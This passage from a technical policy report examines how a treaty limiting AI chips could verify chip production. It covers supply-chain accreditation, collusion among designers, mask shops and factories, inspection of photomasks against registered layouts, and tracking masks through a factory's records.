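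Securing someone else's factory is expensive too. *IBM Secures $576M DMEA Contract for Semiconductor Supply Chain Support* (Cooper, 2024) reports that IBM could receive up to $576 million over ten years to secure chip production in Vermont, New York and Canada. Divided evenly, that is about $19 million a year for each of the three locations. At the same rate, a treaty that covered 50 factories would cost nearly $1 billion a year. This estimate is crude because the $576 million is a maximum and covers engineering services and software licences as well as guards and surveillance.

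Blessing found that the department often let contractors skip trusted suppliers because of cost or deadlines. A treaty that allowed this would soon be undermined, because every chipmaker has deadlines it could cite. The department buys too few chips to influence the industry, but governments enforcing a treaty would have more leverage because they could make registration a condition of running a factory.

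### From trusted sites to measured assurance

Over the past decade, policy has shifted from trust based on who made a chip towards trust based on evidence that the chip is sound. In 2017, NDIA proposed three levels of trust, based on the threat to a chip and the damage that compromising it would cause. It also reviewed ways to use commercial factories for military work.

One option was split fabrication, in which an advanced commercial factory makes the transistor layers and a trusted factory adds the wiring. NDIA thought this impractical in the near term. The two factories would have to align their masks, use compatible materials and share trade secrets, and each new pairing would in effect be a new manufacturing process. The same obstacles would make it difficult for a cheater to send half-made wafers to an undeclared factory for finishing, though a government could spend years preparing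 one pairing.

The 2024 instruction still required accredited suppliers for custom chips in critical systems. If none was available, the head of the military service or agency buying the chip had to approve another source. The 2025 instruction lists three options:

- an accredited supplier;
- "evidence-based assurance", which uses evidence such as test results and the chip's security features;
- another risk-based method that the head of the service or agency approves.

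It keeps the older requirement to use accredited suppliers for custom chips when they are available.

In August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of ways an adversary could compromise a custom chip. Its 18 categories include design requirements, design software and circuit blocks bought from other companies. The agency also published the first of three planned guides to levels of assurance, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The chip technology company Rambus says that programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should do extra checks if any stage takes place outside the trusted system. The first guide mainly covers packages with a single die, so an H100 package, with its separate memory and interposer, would fall outside its scope.

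In late 2026, accreditation is still the rule for custom military chips, though measurement supplements it and sometimes replaces it. For the most advanced manufacturing processes, the department has turned to Intel, awarding it $3 billion in 2024 for a program called Secure Enclave. Blessing warns that the department is again exposed to one company's commercial decisions.

### When the customer may be cheating too

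All of this relies on a customer who checks the chip against the true design and complains if something is wrong. A customer who ordered an illegal chip would have no reason to complain, and neither would the supplier who made it.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards institute NIST, ranks threats by who is cooperating. Its first example is a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that sabotages a chip or leaks its secrets. If the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines circuit blocks from different sources) all cooperate, the threat scores 10. It scores 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. The scores only rank the threats, so an 8 is not necessarily a third worse than a 6.

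The designer matters most because it knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to find. In the paper's second example, design theft, the designer is the victim. The paper says that "there is no security if the designer is compromised", but a treaty has to start from the assumption that the designer is compromised.

The paper's method also works for masks and undeclared chips, though the paper doesn't cover them. The table applies the method to a registry, using evidence from earlier sections.

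| Who cooperates | What they could do | Who could still expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Factory alone | Print extra wafers with registered masks | Inspectors with reliable records of mask use |
| Mask shop and factory | Make and use an unlisted copy of a mask | The supplier of the blank |
| Designer and factory | Register a false layout and order masks for a different one | An independent mask shop |
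| Designer, mask shop and factory | Make a whole chip with matching false records | Suppliers of blanks and machines, the packaging company, inspectors on site |

As the group grows, fewer outsiders can contradict it. A single chipmaker with its own design team and mask shop could be the entire group in the last row.

Security clearances would do little to help verify a treaty, because they show that employees are loyal to their own government, even if that government is cheating. They may even help it keep the secret. Suppose 100 people know about a hidden mask set and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it that year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If loyalty and fear of prosecution reduce each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest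 that a treaty should protect whistleblowers even when they hold clearances.

NDIA considered an attack on the masks themselves less likely to succeed because getting past inspection would require collusion. That is reasonable for a customer worried about one corrupt employee. But if the company's managers ordered the false mask, the employees who inspect it would be working for the cheater, so treaty inspectors would have to watch the mask inspection or repeat it.

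Functional tests have a similar problem. Rekhi and colleagues rightly treat testing as a critical stage, since a dishonest tester could let bad chips through. But even an honest tester normally checks a chip against the designer's specification, so an undeclared accelerator would pass every test its designer wrote. To detect it, the tester would have to compare the chip with its registry entry.

Some protections could also help a cheater. NDIA describes splitting a sensitive design between two chips made at different foundries, so that neither foundry can work out what the full design does. A company could hide an accelerator from its suppliers in the same way, which is another reason for the registry to record which chips will share a package.

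Other controls still work if someone outside the group operates them. An outside inspector can count masks and rejected plates and keep the custody log. A laboratory can also run destructive checks, stripping sample chips layer by layer and comparing them with the layout. NDIA put the cost at $100,000 to $500,000 per check. Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and use the registered layout, and they would still learn nothing about chips the factory had kept out of the sample.

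An independent mask shop could be more useful to a treaty than to the Pentagon. NDIA says that pairing a trusted mask shop with an untrusted factory "closes the front and back doors but leaves the windows open", because the factory can still leak the design. Leaks harm companies but wouldn't invalidate a registry. Inspectors need the mask shop to report truthfully which patterns it drew, and they need a way to detect masks made elsewhere.

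A treaty could therefore accredit suppliers by site and by service, as DMEA does. It would need its own reviewers, including some from rival countries. Annual visits would be far too infrequent, because a shop could draw 20 secret EUV masks in about ten days and clear away the evidence long before the next visit. Inspectors would need continuous records from the machines and the right to arrive unannounced.

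Accredited lines would be difficult to inspect because their staff work under secrecy rules and arms export controls that would normally keep foreign inspectors away from the designs. China would have good reason to suspect that a closed American line might be making AI chips, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese one. As a compromise, inspectors could count blanks, masks and wafers at such a line, and measure the size of each exposure field and die, without opening design files. That would limit how many large chips the line could make in secret, though inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were for.

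## Checking that a mask carries the declared pattern

Once a mask shop has delivered a mask, inspectors need to know whether it carries the pattern in its registry entry. A mask looks so different from the designer's layout that inspectors can't compare the two directly. They have to compare the layout with the mask data, then the mask data with the mask itself.

### What the foundry changes

The foundry corrects the layout's shapes and splits dense layers between masks. It may also add fill and assist features. Assist features are thin bars that sharpen the image of a nearby shape but are too small to print themselves. If a layout has a row of square contact holes, an inspector looking at one of the finished masks might find half the holes missing, the rest distorted, and many shapes that the designer never drew.

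Masks increasingly differ from the layouts they are made from. In the survey by Fujimura and Willis, 75% of the experts agreed that 2-nanometre chips need curved shapes from inverse lithography. In a later survey by the eBeam Initiative (2025), an industry group, 40% thought High NA scanners would require assist features of 15 nanometres or less on the mask. Companies haven't settled on a way to store curves. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) mentions Bézier curves, B-splines and chains of short straight lines. The same mask would have a different file in each format, and therefore a different cryptographic commitment, so the registry would have to choose one.

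### From layout to mask data

The foundry holds both files, so inspectors could compare them at its site, using their own software on a disconnected computer. The software would simulate the image that each mask prints, combine the images of any layer split across several masks, and compare the result with the registered layout. Some processes print lines with one mask and cut them with another, so the software would have to subtract the cuts from the lines. It also has to account for everything the designer didn't draw. Assist features should vanish in the simulation, and fill shapes should not connect to the circuit's wires. The inspectors would leave with a list of mismatches, and the designer would never see the foundry's corrections.

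The simulation does not need to be as accurate as the foundry's own. A rough model of the scanner's optics should be enough to show that a mask prints an accelerator instead of a network switch, though not to judge whether a wire is slightly too narrow. The foundry might prefer to rerun its correction software on the registered layout while inspectors watch, and show that the output matches the mask data. This would reveal even less to inspectors, but the correction recipe could contain an instruction to add a forbidden shape, so inspectors should insist on the simulation.

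*Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha of George Washington University, proposes recording the changes as staff make them. Every computer that edits layouts at the factory would have a security chip. When someone saves an edit, the security chip hashes it together with the previous hash and a note of who made the edit, where and when. It signs the result, and the factory sends the signed record to the designer, who can recompute the hash and check the edit. The final hash would also appear on the finished chip, as a visible mark or in a small register that anyone can read through one of the chip's pins. Printing the whole log instead would take up more of the chip but help trace a change to the person who made it.

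This would give inspectors an explanation for each difference between the layout and the mask data. However, Bloom and colleagues trust the factory's owner and only try to catch a dishonest employee, who they assume can't tamper with the hardware. Under a treaty, the owner may be the cheater, so inspectors would have to install and seal the security chips themselves. They would also have to review the edits, because a change can be logged with a valid signature and still be forbidden.

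### From mask data to the plate

The mask shop is the natural place for the second comparison because it has the plate, the mask data and an inspection machine, and it doesn't need the layout. Lasertec (2026), which makes such machines, describes three inspection methods. Die-to-die inspection compares neighbouring copies of a chip on the same mask. Single-die inspection looks for defects within one die, without an outside reference. Die-to-database inspection compares the mask with its design data and treats any difference as a defect.

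Mask makers use these three methods to check whether a mask is well made, but inspectors need to know which chip it is for. A flawless mask for an undeclared accelerator could pass all three.

| Method | What the machine compares the die with | Flawless mask for an undeclared chip |
|---|---|---|
| Die-to-die | Another copy on the same mask | Passes |
| Single-die | Nothing outside the die | Passes |
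| Die-to-database, operator's choice of file | Possibly the undeclared chip's own data | Passes if the file matches the mask |
| Die-to-database, registered file | The declared chip's data | Fails |

Before the inspection starts, inspectors should check the reference file against the commitment in the registry. The registered file is a good reference only if it has already passed the comparison with the layout. Bloom and colleagues note that ordinary mask inspection doesn't catch changes made at the factory's editing computers. By the time the mask exists, such a change is in the reference file too.

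The largest accelerators fit this procedure well. A die that fills the exposure field is the only one on its mask, so the mask maker has no second copy to compare it with and already has a reason to use die-to-database inspection. The comparison can also run outside the inspection machine. According to an SPIE abstract, one Lasertec model can send full images of masks for TSMC's 3-nanometre process to TSMC's own computers, where TSMC is developing software to compare them with the database. Intel's mask shop also separates the machine from the computing, according to another SPIE abstract. Inspectors could copy the images and run their own comparison in the next room, as long as they had watched the right plate go into the machine.

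Inspectors would then have to deal with the false alarms. The SPIE abstracts describe operators reviewing 50 to several hundred suspected defects per mask at 45 nanometres and below. At finer processes, a more sensitive setting could multiply the harmless detections by 5 to 20. Software now sorts many of them, and one program agreed with human operators more than 90% of the time. A cheater could hide a forbidden change by classifying it as harmless, so inspectors should see the detections that the shop dismissed as well as those it repaired.

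Inspectors also need to check the reference image. Real masks never have perfectly sharp edges, so the machine has to create this image by predicting how a correctly made mask would look. In *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography*, Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues (2024) use machine learning for this prediction, which reduces the effect of rough edges. Whoever trains such a model has some influence over which differences it ignores. Inspectors could test the model with a mask that contains changes they planted.

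Inspectors may sometimes be able to skip the mask data. Semiconductor Engineering's *Experts at the Table* describes AIMS, a Zeiss machine that mask makers use to check repairs. It lights a mask as the scanner would and photographs the image that the wafer would receive. That image should look much more like the layout than the mask does, so inspectors could compare it directly with the layout without learning the foundry's corrections. They would still have to know how the foundry had split the layer. Time on these machines is scarce, so this would work better for a few small areas than for a whole mask.

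### EUV masks

Many inspection machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long for some EUV masks. In *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography*, Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues compare this to inspecting an ordinary mask with mid-infrared light. At this wavelength, the fine patterns of a 5-nanometre process have too little contrast, and bumps or pits beneath the mirror layers may not show up at all. The light also can't pass through an EUV pellicle, a silicon membrane less than 50 nanometres thick. Machines with a single electron beam can resolve finer details but take too long to cover a mask.

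Lasertec, where Miyai and colleagues work, introduced a machine in 2019 that inspects patterned masks with EUV light. It can inspect a mask through its pellicle and detect defects that would change a printed feature's width by about 10%. But according to the SPIE abstract, TSMC's engineers later found that an improved 193-nanometre machine could detect every printable defect they were looking for on 3-nanometre masks, at a lower cost. Inspectors may therefore be able to use the cheaper machines if they examine the mask before the shop fits its pellicle. To check the mask again at the factory, they will need either EUV light or permission to remove the pellicle, which means more cleaning and another inspection.

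A missing wire is a much larger change than a 10% difference in width. A machine good enough for production should therefore be able to detect many malicious edits, provided it scans the right area and has a trustworthy reference.

### Time and machines

For processes of 90 nanometres and above, Lasertec advertises inspection times as short as 22 minutes per mask. At that speed, a set of 30 masks would take 11 hours. Public data on EUV mask inspection times is poor. *Future proofing photomask quality for 3nm and beyond*, an article by the software vendor Averroes, gives 3 to 5 hours for an optical inspection. At that rate, 20 EUV masks would take 60 to 100 hours. Newer machines may be much quicker, since Lasertec (2025) says its latest EUV model for chip factories is three times as fast as its 2019 model.

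Curved shapes will require more computing. Todoroki (2023), in *Actinic patterned mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography*, explains that software approximates each curve as a polygon with many corners, so the reference takes more data and more time to prepare.

Inspecting all of the roughly 560,000 masks the industry makes each year would keep about 23 machines running around the clock if each mask took 22 minutes, or 256 machines if each took four hours. Mask shops already own inspection machines and use them to check masks before shipping, and factories inspect masks on arrival and periodically afterwards. A treaty body would mostly need staff, computers and access to those inspections. It might want a few machines of its own to repeat inspections that gave suspicious results.

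### Checking random windows

Inspectors could save time by examining only some small patches, or windows, of each mask. The mathematics is the same as for sampling chips. If a fraction f of the windows contain a forbidden change, the chance that n random windows find it is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each window covers 0.1 by 0.1 mm on the wafer, a mask with a full exposure field has 85,800 windows. The table shows how many windows inspectors would have to examine. The values of f in the first three rows are invented.

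| Change to the mask | f | Windows for a 90% chance | Windows for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different chip across the whole die | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| One block replaced | 0.05 | 45 | 90 |
| Small edits in many places | 0.01 | 230 | 459 |
| One tiny edit | 1/85,800 | 77,220 | 84,942 |

The first row is conservative because two different chips would probably differ in far more than half of their windows. The last row assumes that inspectors never examine the same window twice. The formula allows repeats, so for a single tiny edit it would give more windows than the mask contains.

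Random checks are therefore very likely to catch a substituted chip but very unlikely to find one small edit. Checking a thousand windows would find the edit only about 1.2% of the time. If inspectors didn't know which of 89 masks carried it, they would have about 7.6 million windows to choose from. These figures also assume that inspectors always recognise a changed window when they check it. If they recognise it only half the time, f is effectively halved, and if the machine can't resolve the change, checking more windows won't help.

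Inspectors should choose the windows after the mask is in the machine, using random numbers that neither they nor the factory could have predicted. Otherwise the factory could prepare a mask that is correct only where the inspectors will look.

Inspectors could also choose specific areas to examine. A required safeguard that covered 1 mm² would take up 100 windows on each mask, or 8,900 across a set of 89 masks. But a cheater might cut the safeguard's power supply elsewhere on the chip, so inspectors would also have to trace its connections.

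### Experiments on finished chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues used four chips to test how well people can find small differences between a layout and a real chip. The red team made ten small changes to each chip's layout file, so that it no longer matched the chip. Four were extra logic cells (small standard circuits, such as gates) and six were replacements of one cell by another. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the transistor layer with an electron microscope and compared every cell with the file.

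| Process | Cells | Area | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for an engineer to review by hand. The changes affected only about 0.001% of the cells, whereas a completely different chip would have been obvious at once.

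The chips were tiny, though. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, photographing one layer of an 800 mm² accelerator would take one microscope about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, and would produce about 300,000 false alarms. A leading accelerator also has much smaller features than that chip.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a better method, which compares the positions of the vias (the vertical connections) in each cell with their average positions across many copies of that type of cell. It found all 40 changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the chips, but more on the 65-nanometre one, where bright spots in the images looked like vias.

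They also found that some cells with different functions look the same in such images, most often at 28 nanometres. Better microscopes would not fully solve this, because the similarity comes from the cells' design. But designers can avoid the cells that look alike. In a 28-nanometre test design, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013%, so a treaty could reasonably require it for approved safeguards. Inspecting the masks should also help, because if a factory makes two kinds of cell with the same process steps, their patterns must differ on at least one mask, even if the difference is invisible from the back of the chip.

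To check the wiring, inspectors would also need images of the metal layers. *SAMSEM* (2026) describes software that traces metal lines automatically. Its developers trained and tested it on images of 14 chips. The images from opening a single chip often take up hundreds of gigabytes. Karadağ and colleagues add that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, since a mistake in removing a layer can't be undone.

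Careful design can make tampering harder without ruling it out. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 60 layouts of three designs with existing protections against a dishonest factory. Some protections were ineffective, and the better ones still left tens to thousands of ways to add a malicious circuit.

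### Detecting a swapped mask during production

A factory could show inspectors the right mask and print with another. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the University of Southern California, proposes a way to detect swapped or added masks from the wafers. Factories already measure wafers with electron microscopes during production. The method would combine these measurements into an image of each layer, remove the effect of the optical corrections and compare the result with the original layout. The factory would accept a wafer only if the two matched.

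This would be quicker and cheaper than taking chips apart, and it wouldn't destroy them. It would probably catch a mask for a different chip, since almost any part of the image would be wrong, but it would be much less likely to catch a small edit. The application allows a neural network to sharpen the images and fill in missing regions, and the network could fill a region with the most likely pattern, hiding the change that inspectors are looking for. Inspectors should therefore count filled regions as unexamined. They would also need the measurements directly from the microscopes, because a dishonest factory could supply old images of wafers made with the declared mask.

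### Which treaty rules need the stricter check

Under a ban on AI chips, inspectors mainly have to detect masks for a different product from the one registered, such as an accelerator registered as a network switch. A production cap requires the same check, along with records of how often the factory uses each mask. In both cases, checking fewer than a hundred random windows on each of several masks would usually be enough. A cheater would rarely gain much from a tiny edit, since moving a few wires doesn't turn a network switch into an accelerator. The main exception is a chip with disabled arithmetic units that new wiring could switch on.

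A rule that requires safeguards in chips is far harder to check, because one small edit could disable a safeguard. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) argue in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* that a dishonest factory could get around locks built into chips with minimal changes to the masks. Inspectors would therefore have to compare every mask in full with the registered data, and that data with the approved layout.

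That would be practical if the treaty approved only a few designs. Fifty accelerator designs with 89 masks each would require 4,450 masks. At four hours per mask, two machines could inspect them all in about a year. Spare copies and replacements would need the same inspection.

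## Following each mask inside the factory

Checking a mask's pattern helps only if the factory then prints with that mask. Chip factories already track their masks because a mix-up can ruin a batch of wafers. Inspectors could build on these tracking systems, but they would have to decide how far to trust them, since the factories own them.

### From the loading dock to the scanner

Masks travel in protective boxes called pods. An EUV mask has two, one inside the other, because it can't rely on a conventional pellicle to keep particles off the pattern. SEMI's *Specification for Mechanical Features of EUV Pod for 150 mm EUVL Reticles*, or E152, sets the pod's main dimensions so that it fits machines from different makers. The same pod is used for shipping, transport and storage. SEMI lists the 2019 revision as inactive, so a treaty should refer to whichever version factories are using when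 the treaty takes effect.

The factory first inspects the mask for particles and other defects that might print onto wafers. It then puts the mask in an automated store. One such store, Brooks' *GuardianPro-X*, holds up to 2,496 masks and 68 pods.

Some stores keep masks in their pods and others keep them bare. Wiesler and Mariano (2006) explain in *Reticle Management System*, a Brooks patent, that a store that keeps masks in pods can usually confirm which pod is on a shelf but not what is in it. A bare store can identify each mask. Their database records every mask's current and previous location, how often staff have taken it out and who did so last. Staff must also declare why they want the mask. If the reason is anything other than production, such as cleaning or repair, a qualified person must service the mask before it can be used for printing again.

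Overhead vehicles can carry the pod to the scanner. An EUV mask goes in and out of its pods many times a day, according to *Protecting and Transporting Extreme*, a guide from the pod maker Entegris. *System for using a two part cover for protecting a reticle* (del Puerto, Loopstra and colleagues, 2005), an ASML patent, describes how a mask enters an EUV scanner. One station reads a mark or electronic tag on the pod. The machine opens the pod in clean gas, where a second station can read the code on the mask itself. The mask then passes through a load lock, a small chamber that pumps out the air, into the vacuum where the scanner prints. Several masks can wait there in an internal library. Afterwards the mask returns to the store or goes for inspection or cleaning.

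Along the way, the factory relies on five identifiers.

| Identifier | What it tells the factory | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code on the plate | Which mask this should be | Whether the pattern belongs to that code |
| Tag on the pod | Which mask should be inside | Whether that mask is inside |
| Position in the store | Where the machine last put the mask | Whether someone has moved it by hand |
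| Name in the exposure recipe | Which mask the scanner should use | What that mask will print |
| Alignment marks | Whether the mask is in the right position | Usually, which mask it is |

EUV masks can carry a Data Matrix code, a square of dots similar to a QR code, on the patterned side. SEMI's *Specification for Use of Data Matrix Symbology for Automated Identification* (2005) fixes the symbol's geometry and location but not the format of the data it holds. A treaty could therefore require a registry number in the code without changing the standard.

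Each mask's ID number should identify both the pattern and the individual plate. *Semiconductor Process System and Method* (2022), a patent application, gives the example of a pattern called AA123B and a plate called AA123B-2. Without the last digit, a factory that found a defect on its wafers could not tell which of several copies had caused it. Inspectors would also need that digit to notice an extra copy.

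### What the scanner checks

In *Semiconductor Process System and Method*, the scanner compares the pod's tag with the code on the mask before printing. If they don't match, the system alerts an operator or engineer to check the mask and the pod. If the two codes have different formats, the scanner looks up the correct pair in a database.

The mask also has to be the one named in the recipe. RIT's *ASML Stepper* (2022), a manual from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes this check on an older machine. The machine reads the barcode as the mask leaves its carrier, and the recipe contains the expected code. If a mask has no barcode, users type in a name each time they load it. UCSB's *ASML 5500* describes what to do if a user mistypes the code and the machine stops with the message "Reticle Not Present". The user aborts the job and copies the right name from the machine's list of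 loaded masks into the recipe. So the machine compares two names and does not look at the circuit. Commercial factories leave much less to the operator, but even a fully automated check on names can't detect a mask that has the right name and the wrong circuit.

Next the scanner lines up the mask. On the RIT machine, two marks near the corners guide the mask onto its table, and two more, 139 mm apart, line up with fixed marks beside the wafer. Every mask for that machine presumably has its marks in the same places. The scanner described in a TSMC patent, *Lithography system and method* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to recognising a particular mask. It compares a live image of marks on the mask with stored reference images, then moves the mask until the two agree. A mask with different marks might fail this test, but a cheater could draw the expected marks around a different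 circuit.

The factory's scheduling software can also block a mask. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes how GlobalFoundries handles two copies of the same mask at its factory in Malta, New York. The software blocks the first copy on half of the scanners and the second copy on the other half, so that the two never end up at the same scanner. A registry could use such blocks to stop any unregistered mask without modifying the scanners. However, the factory's own staff can remove the blocks. GlobalFoundries has a second employee check the plan that sets them, and under a treaty an inspector could do this check.

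### How the records link a mask to a wafer

SEMI's *Specification for Reticle and Pod Management (RPMS)*, or E109, standardizes the messages that scanners, mask inspection machines and bare-mask stores exchange with the factory's main computer. SEMI first published it in 2001 and reapproved the current version in 2023. According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, factories that process 300 mm wafers require it on equipment that uses masks. PDF Solutions sells software for the standard and so may overstate how widely it is required, but leading factories would be hard to run without such a standard.

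The machines report when a pod arrives, when its door opens, when a mask occupies a location, and when the factory assigns a mask to a lot. They also report inspections and use. The standard's list does not include cleaning and repair machines, so inspectors would need other records of cleaning and repair.

The most useful record for a treaty is the exposure event, which links a wafer lot, a layer, a scanner and a mask. These records would let inspectors trace the lot number on a finished chip to the chip's masks. If the chip needed 89 masks, the lot should have at least 89 exposure events, and more if the factory had to redo a layer.

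The invented log below follows one mask for a morning. SW7-M2-1 is the first copy of the mask for the second metal layer of a network switch. Each lot has 25 wafers, which take 12 minutes at 125 wafers an hour.

| Time | Machine | Event | Lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Store 2 | SW7-M2-1 leaves in pod 212 | |
| 09:15 | Scanner 4 | Pod tag and plate code match | |
| 09:18–09:30 | Scanner 4 | SW7-M2-1 prints metal layer 2 | 5187 |
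| 09:51 | Inspection machine 1 | Inspection of SW7-M2-1 begins | |
| 10:05–10:17 | Scanner 9 | SW7-M2-1 prints metal layer 2 | 5201 |
| 11:20 | Inspection machine 1 | Inspection of SW7-M2-1 ends | |
| 11:41 | Store 2 | SW7-M2-1 returns in pod 212 | |

The 10:05 entry places the mask in scanner 9, but the mask was in the inspection machine at the time, and no pod had brought it to the scanner. The entry looks normal by itself because the mask is registered and lot 5201 is supposed to contain switches.

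Scanner 9's clock might be wrong, which inspectors could check against its other entries. The factory might own a second copy, SW7-M2-2, and have recorded it under the first copy's name. Or scanner 9 might have used an unregistered mask with a copied code. Inspectors should ask where the second copy was at 10:05, then examine a wafer from lot 5201. If the wafer's second metal layer belongs to another chip, the factory used a false mask. If it belongs to the switch, the explanation is either a clerical error or an unlisted copy, and an unlisted copy would still matter under a production cap.

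A cheater could delete the 10:05 row, but then 25 wafers would have a metal layer with no record of the mask that printed it. To hide that, the cheater would have to invent a plausible trip for another mask and change the store, scanner and production line records to match.

### How a factory could relabel a mask

Factories built these systems to stop honest employees from making expensive mistakes. *Semiconductor Process System and Method* describes a system meant to keep defective and misplaced masks out of the scanner. Wiesler and Mariano wanted to stop factories from losing masks or cleaning them too often. Entegris' *200 mm Reticle SMIF Pod* describes pads that help prevent someone from placing the pod on the wrong machine.

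None of this would stop a factory's managers. Rewriting a pod's tag is a normal function, and the scanner in *Semiconductor Process System and Method* can do it automatically. In Wiesler and Mariano's system, supervisors can alter some of the stored information. Editing the database of matching codes can make any pod match any plate, and editing the recipe can make the scanner look for a false name.

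The simplest fraud would begin in a captive mask shop. The shop could draw an accelerator's circuit on a plate and put the switch's code beside it. Every code reader in the factory would then correctly report the false code, so nobody would have to alter the database. The shop would need to do this for every layer of the chip, and the registered switch would need a layer list that matched the accelerator's masks. The accelerator would also need the same die size as the switch, or the exposure program and the cut wafers would reveal the fraud.

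Honest factories may have poor records too. *Reticle Management* (Adam, 2025), a post for the factory software company camLine, argues that many factories still invest too little in managing masks. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is right, inspectors will find many innocent errors, and a false entry could go unnoticed among them.

### Comparing the remedies

A treaty could add five kinds of protection. Most of the technology exists, but using any of the five to verify masks is still only a proposal.

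| Remedy | What it could reveal | How a factory might get around it | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on stores | Someone opened a store without permission | Keep the hidden masks elsewhere | Nuclear inspectors use seals |
| Independent readers or cameras | A plate whose code is not in the registry | Copy a registered code | Cameras that read small codes |
| Immediate commitments to the logs | Later changes to a record | Enter false data from the start | The cryptography |
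| Surprise inventories | Unlisted or missing plates | Move masks before the count | Stores that scan their own shelves |
| Fingerprints of the plates | A different plate with a copied code | Enrol a false plate at the beginning | A patent for masks |

Seals would suit masks that the factory rarely uses, such as spares and masks for old products. Inspectors would have to break and replace the seals on a busy mask store all day, but they could still seal the cabinets that house the readers and the database computer.

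Independent mask readers should be installed at the scanners. Basler's *Semiconductor traceability* advertises optics and software for reading small identification marks, even worn or distorted ones. But an EUV mask may not leave its inner pod until it is deep inside the machine, where an outside camera can't see it. ASML would have to add a second camera there or give inspectors a signed copy of its own reader's output. An independent reader would catch a factory that edited its database or recipes, but it would not detect a false mask with a copied code.

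Committing to the logs would prevent the factory from rewriting them after inspectors became suspicious. A factory that published one commitment each night would have up to 24 hours to alter its records, and a scanner could print 3,000 wafers in that time. If a sealed recorder on the factory's network committed to each message within a minute, the scanner could print only about two wafers in that time. Inspectors would still have to compare the messages with another source, such as the independent readers, to catch false ones.

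A physical fingerprint would deal with the copied code. *Semiconductor Process System and Method* points out that masks with the same intended pattern still differ slightly because of contamination, static damage and variations in manufacturing. Inspectors could measure some of these differences when they first check the mask's pattern, then look for them again later. The patent by Karve, Muthinti and colleagues covers authentication of this general kind. Inspectors would need to choose features that survive cleaning, and take a new fingerprint after every repair. There seems to be no public test of how often such a system would reject a genuine mask after months of production.

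If a treaty could include only two of these measures, the best pair would probably be independent readers at the scanners and immediate commitments. They would turn the factory's records into evidence that its managers could not quietly revise. Occasional pattern checks could then look for false plates.

### A surprise inventory

Suppose a factory has 5,000 masks in its stores and 75 of them are unregistered. Inspectors arrive without warning, choose 100 masks at random and check each against the registry. The chance that the first mask is registered is 4,925/5,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 4,924/4,999, and so on. The chance of finding at least one unregistered mask is therefore

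1 − (4,925/5,000 × 4,924/4,999 × … × 4,826/4,901) ≈ 78%.

Checking about 150 masks would raise the chance to 90%, and about 300 would raise it to 99%. Inspectors should also choose entries from the registry and ask to see the corresponding masks. That would reveal masks that had left the factory without a record.

The 78% figure assumes that inspectors recognise an unregistered mask when they pick it up. If all 75 had codes copied from other masks in the store, reading the codes on 100 plates would reveal a duplicate only about 3% of the time, because the sample would have to include both plates of a pair. A bare store can scan every plate it holds, so inspectors should start with a full scan, which would reveal all 75 duplicates. They could then check the patterns of a random sample.

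The calculation also assumes that the hidden masks are in the store. If the factory kept 60 of the 75 somewhere else, 100 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding any of the other 15. If it kept all 75 elsewhere, the chance would be zero, even if inspectors checked every mask in the store.

Masks could be in the scanners' internal libraries, in inspection or cleaning machines, or in pods on the overhead track. On arrival, inspectors could halt all mask movements and count the masks in those places too. But they could not search every office and vehicle, and a few dozen masks would fit in any one of them.

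A factory has to bring a hidden mask to a scanner to use it. Inspectors could therefore choose exposures at random, hold each mask before it leaves the scanner and check its pattern. If 2% of exposures used hidden masks, 100 checks would have an 87% chance of catching at least one. Equipment that runs all year would have to select the exposures, because a factory that saw inspectors arrive could print only registered chips until they left.

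## Mask wear, cleaning and retirement

A mask collects dirt as it prints wafers, and repeated cleaning slowly damages it. Inspectors could estimate a mask's output from this wear without trusting the factory's logs, but the estimate would be poor because masks last so long. Mask upkeep also produces some records that a registry could use.

### Deep-ultraviolet masks

The best-known problem with masks for 193-nanometre light is haze. Traces of cleaning chemicals and airborne pollution react under the light and form crystals on the mask, which print as defects at the same spot in every exposure field. Levenson (2008) describes good masks failing after a few hundred wafers when factories moved to 65-nanometre chips. A clean could rescue a $100,000 mask but might take a week. Factories have since aimed for much longer intervals between cleans. In a trial with the Taiwanese chipmaker Inotera,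 Entegris set a target of 20,000 wafers before the first clean.

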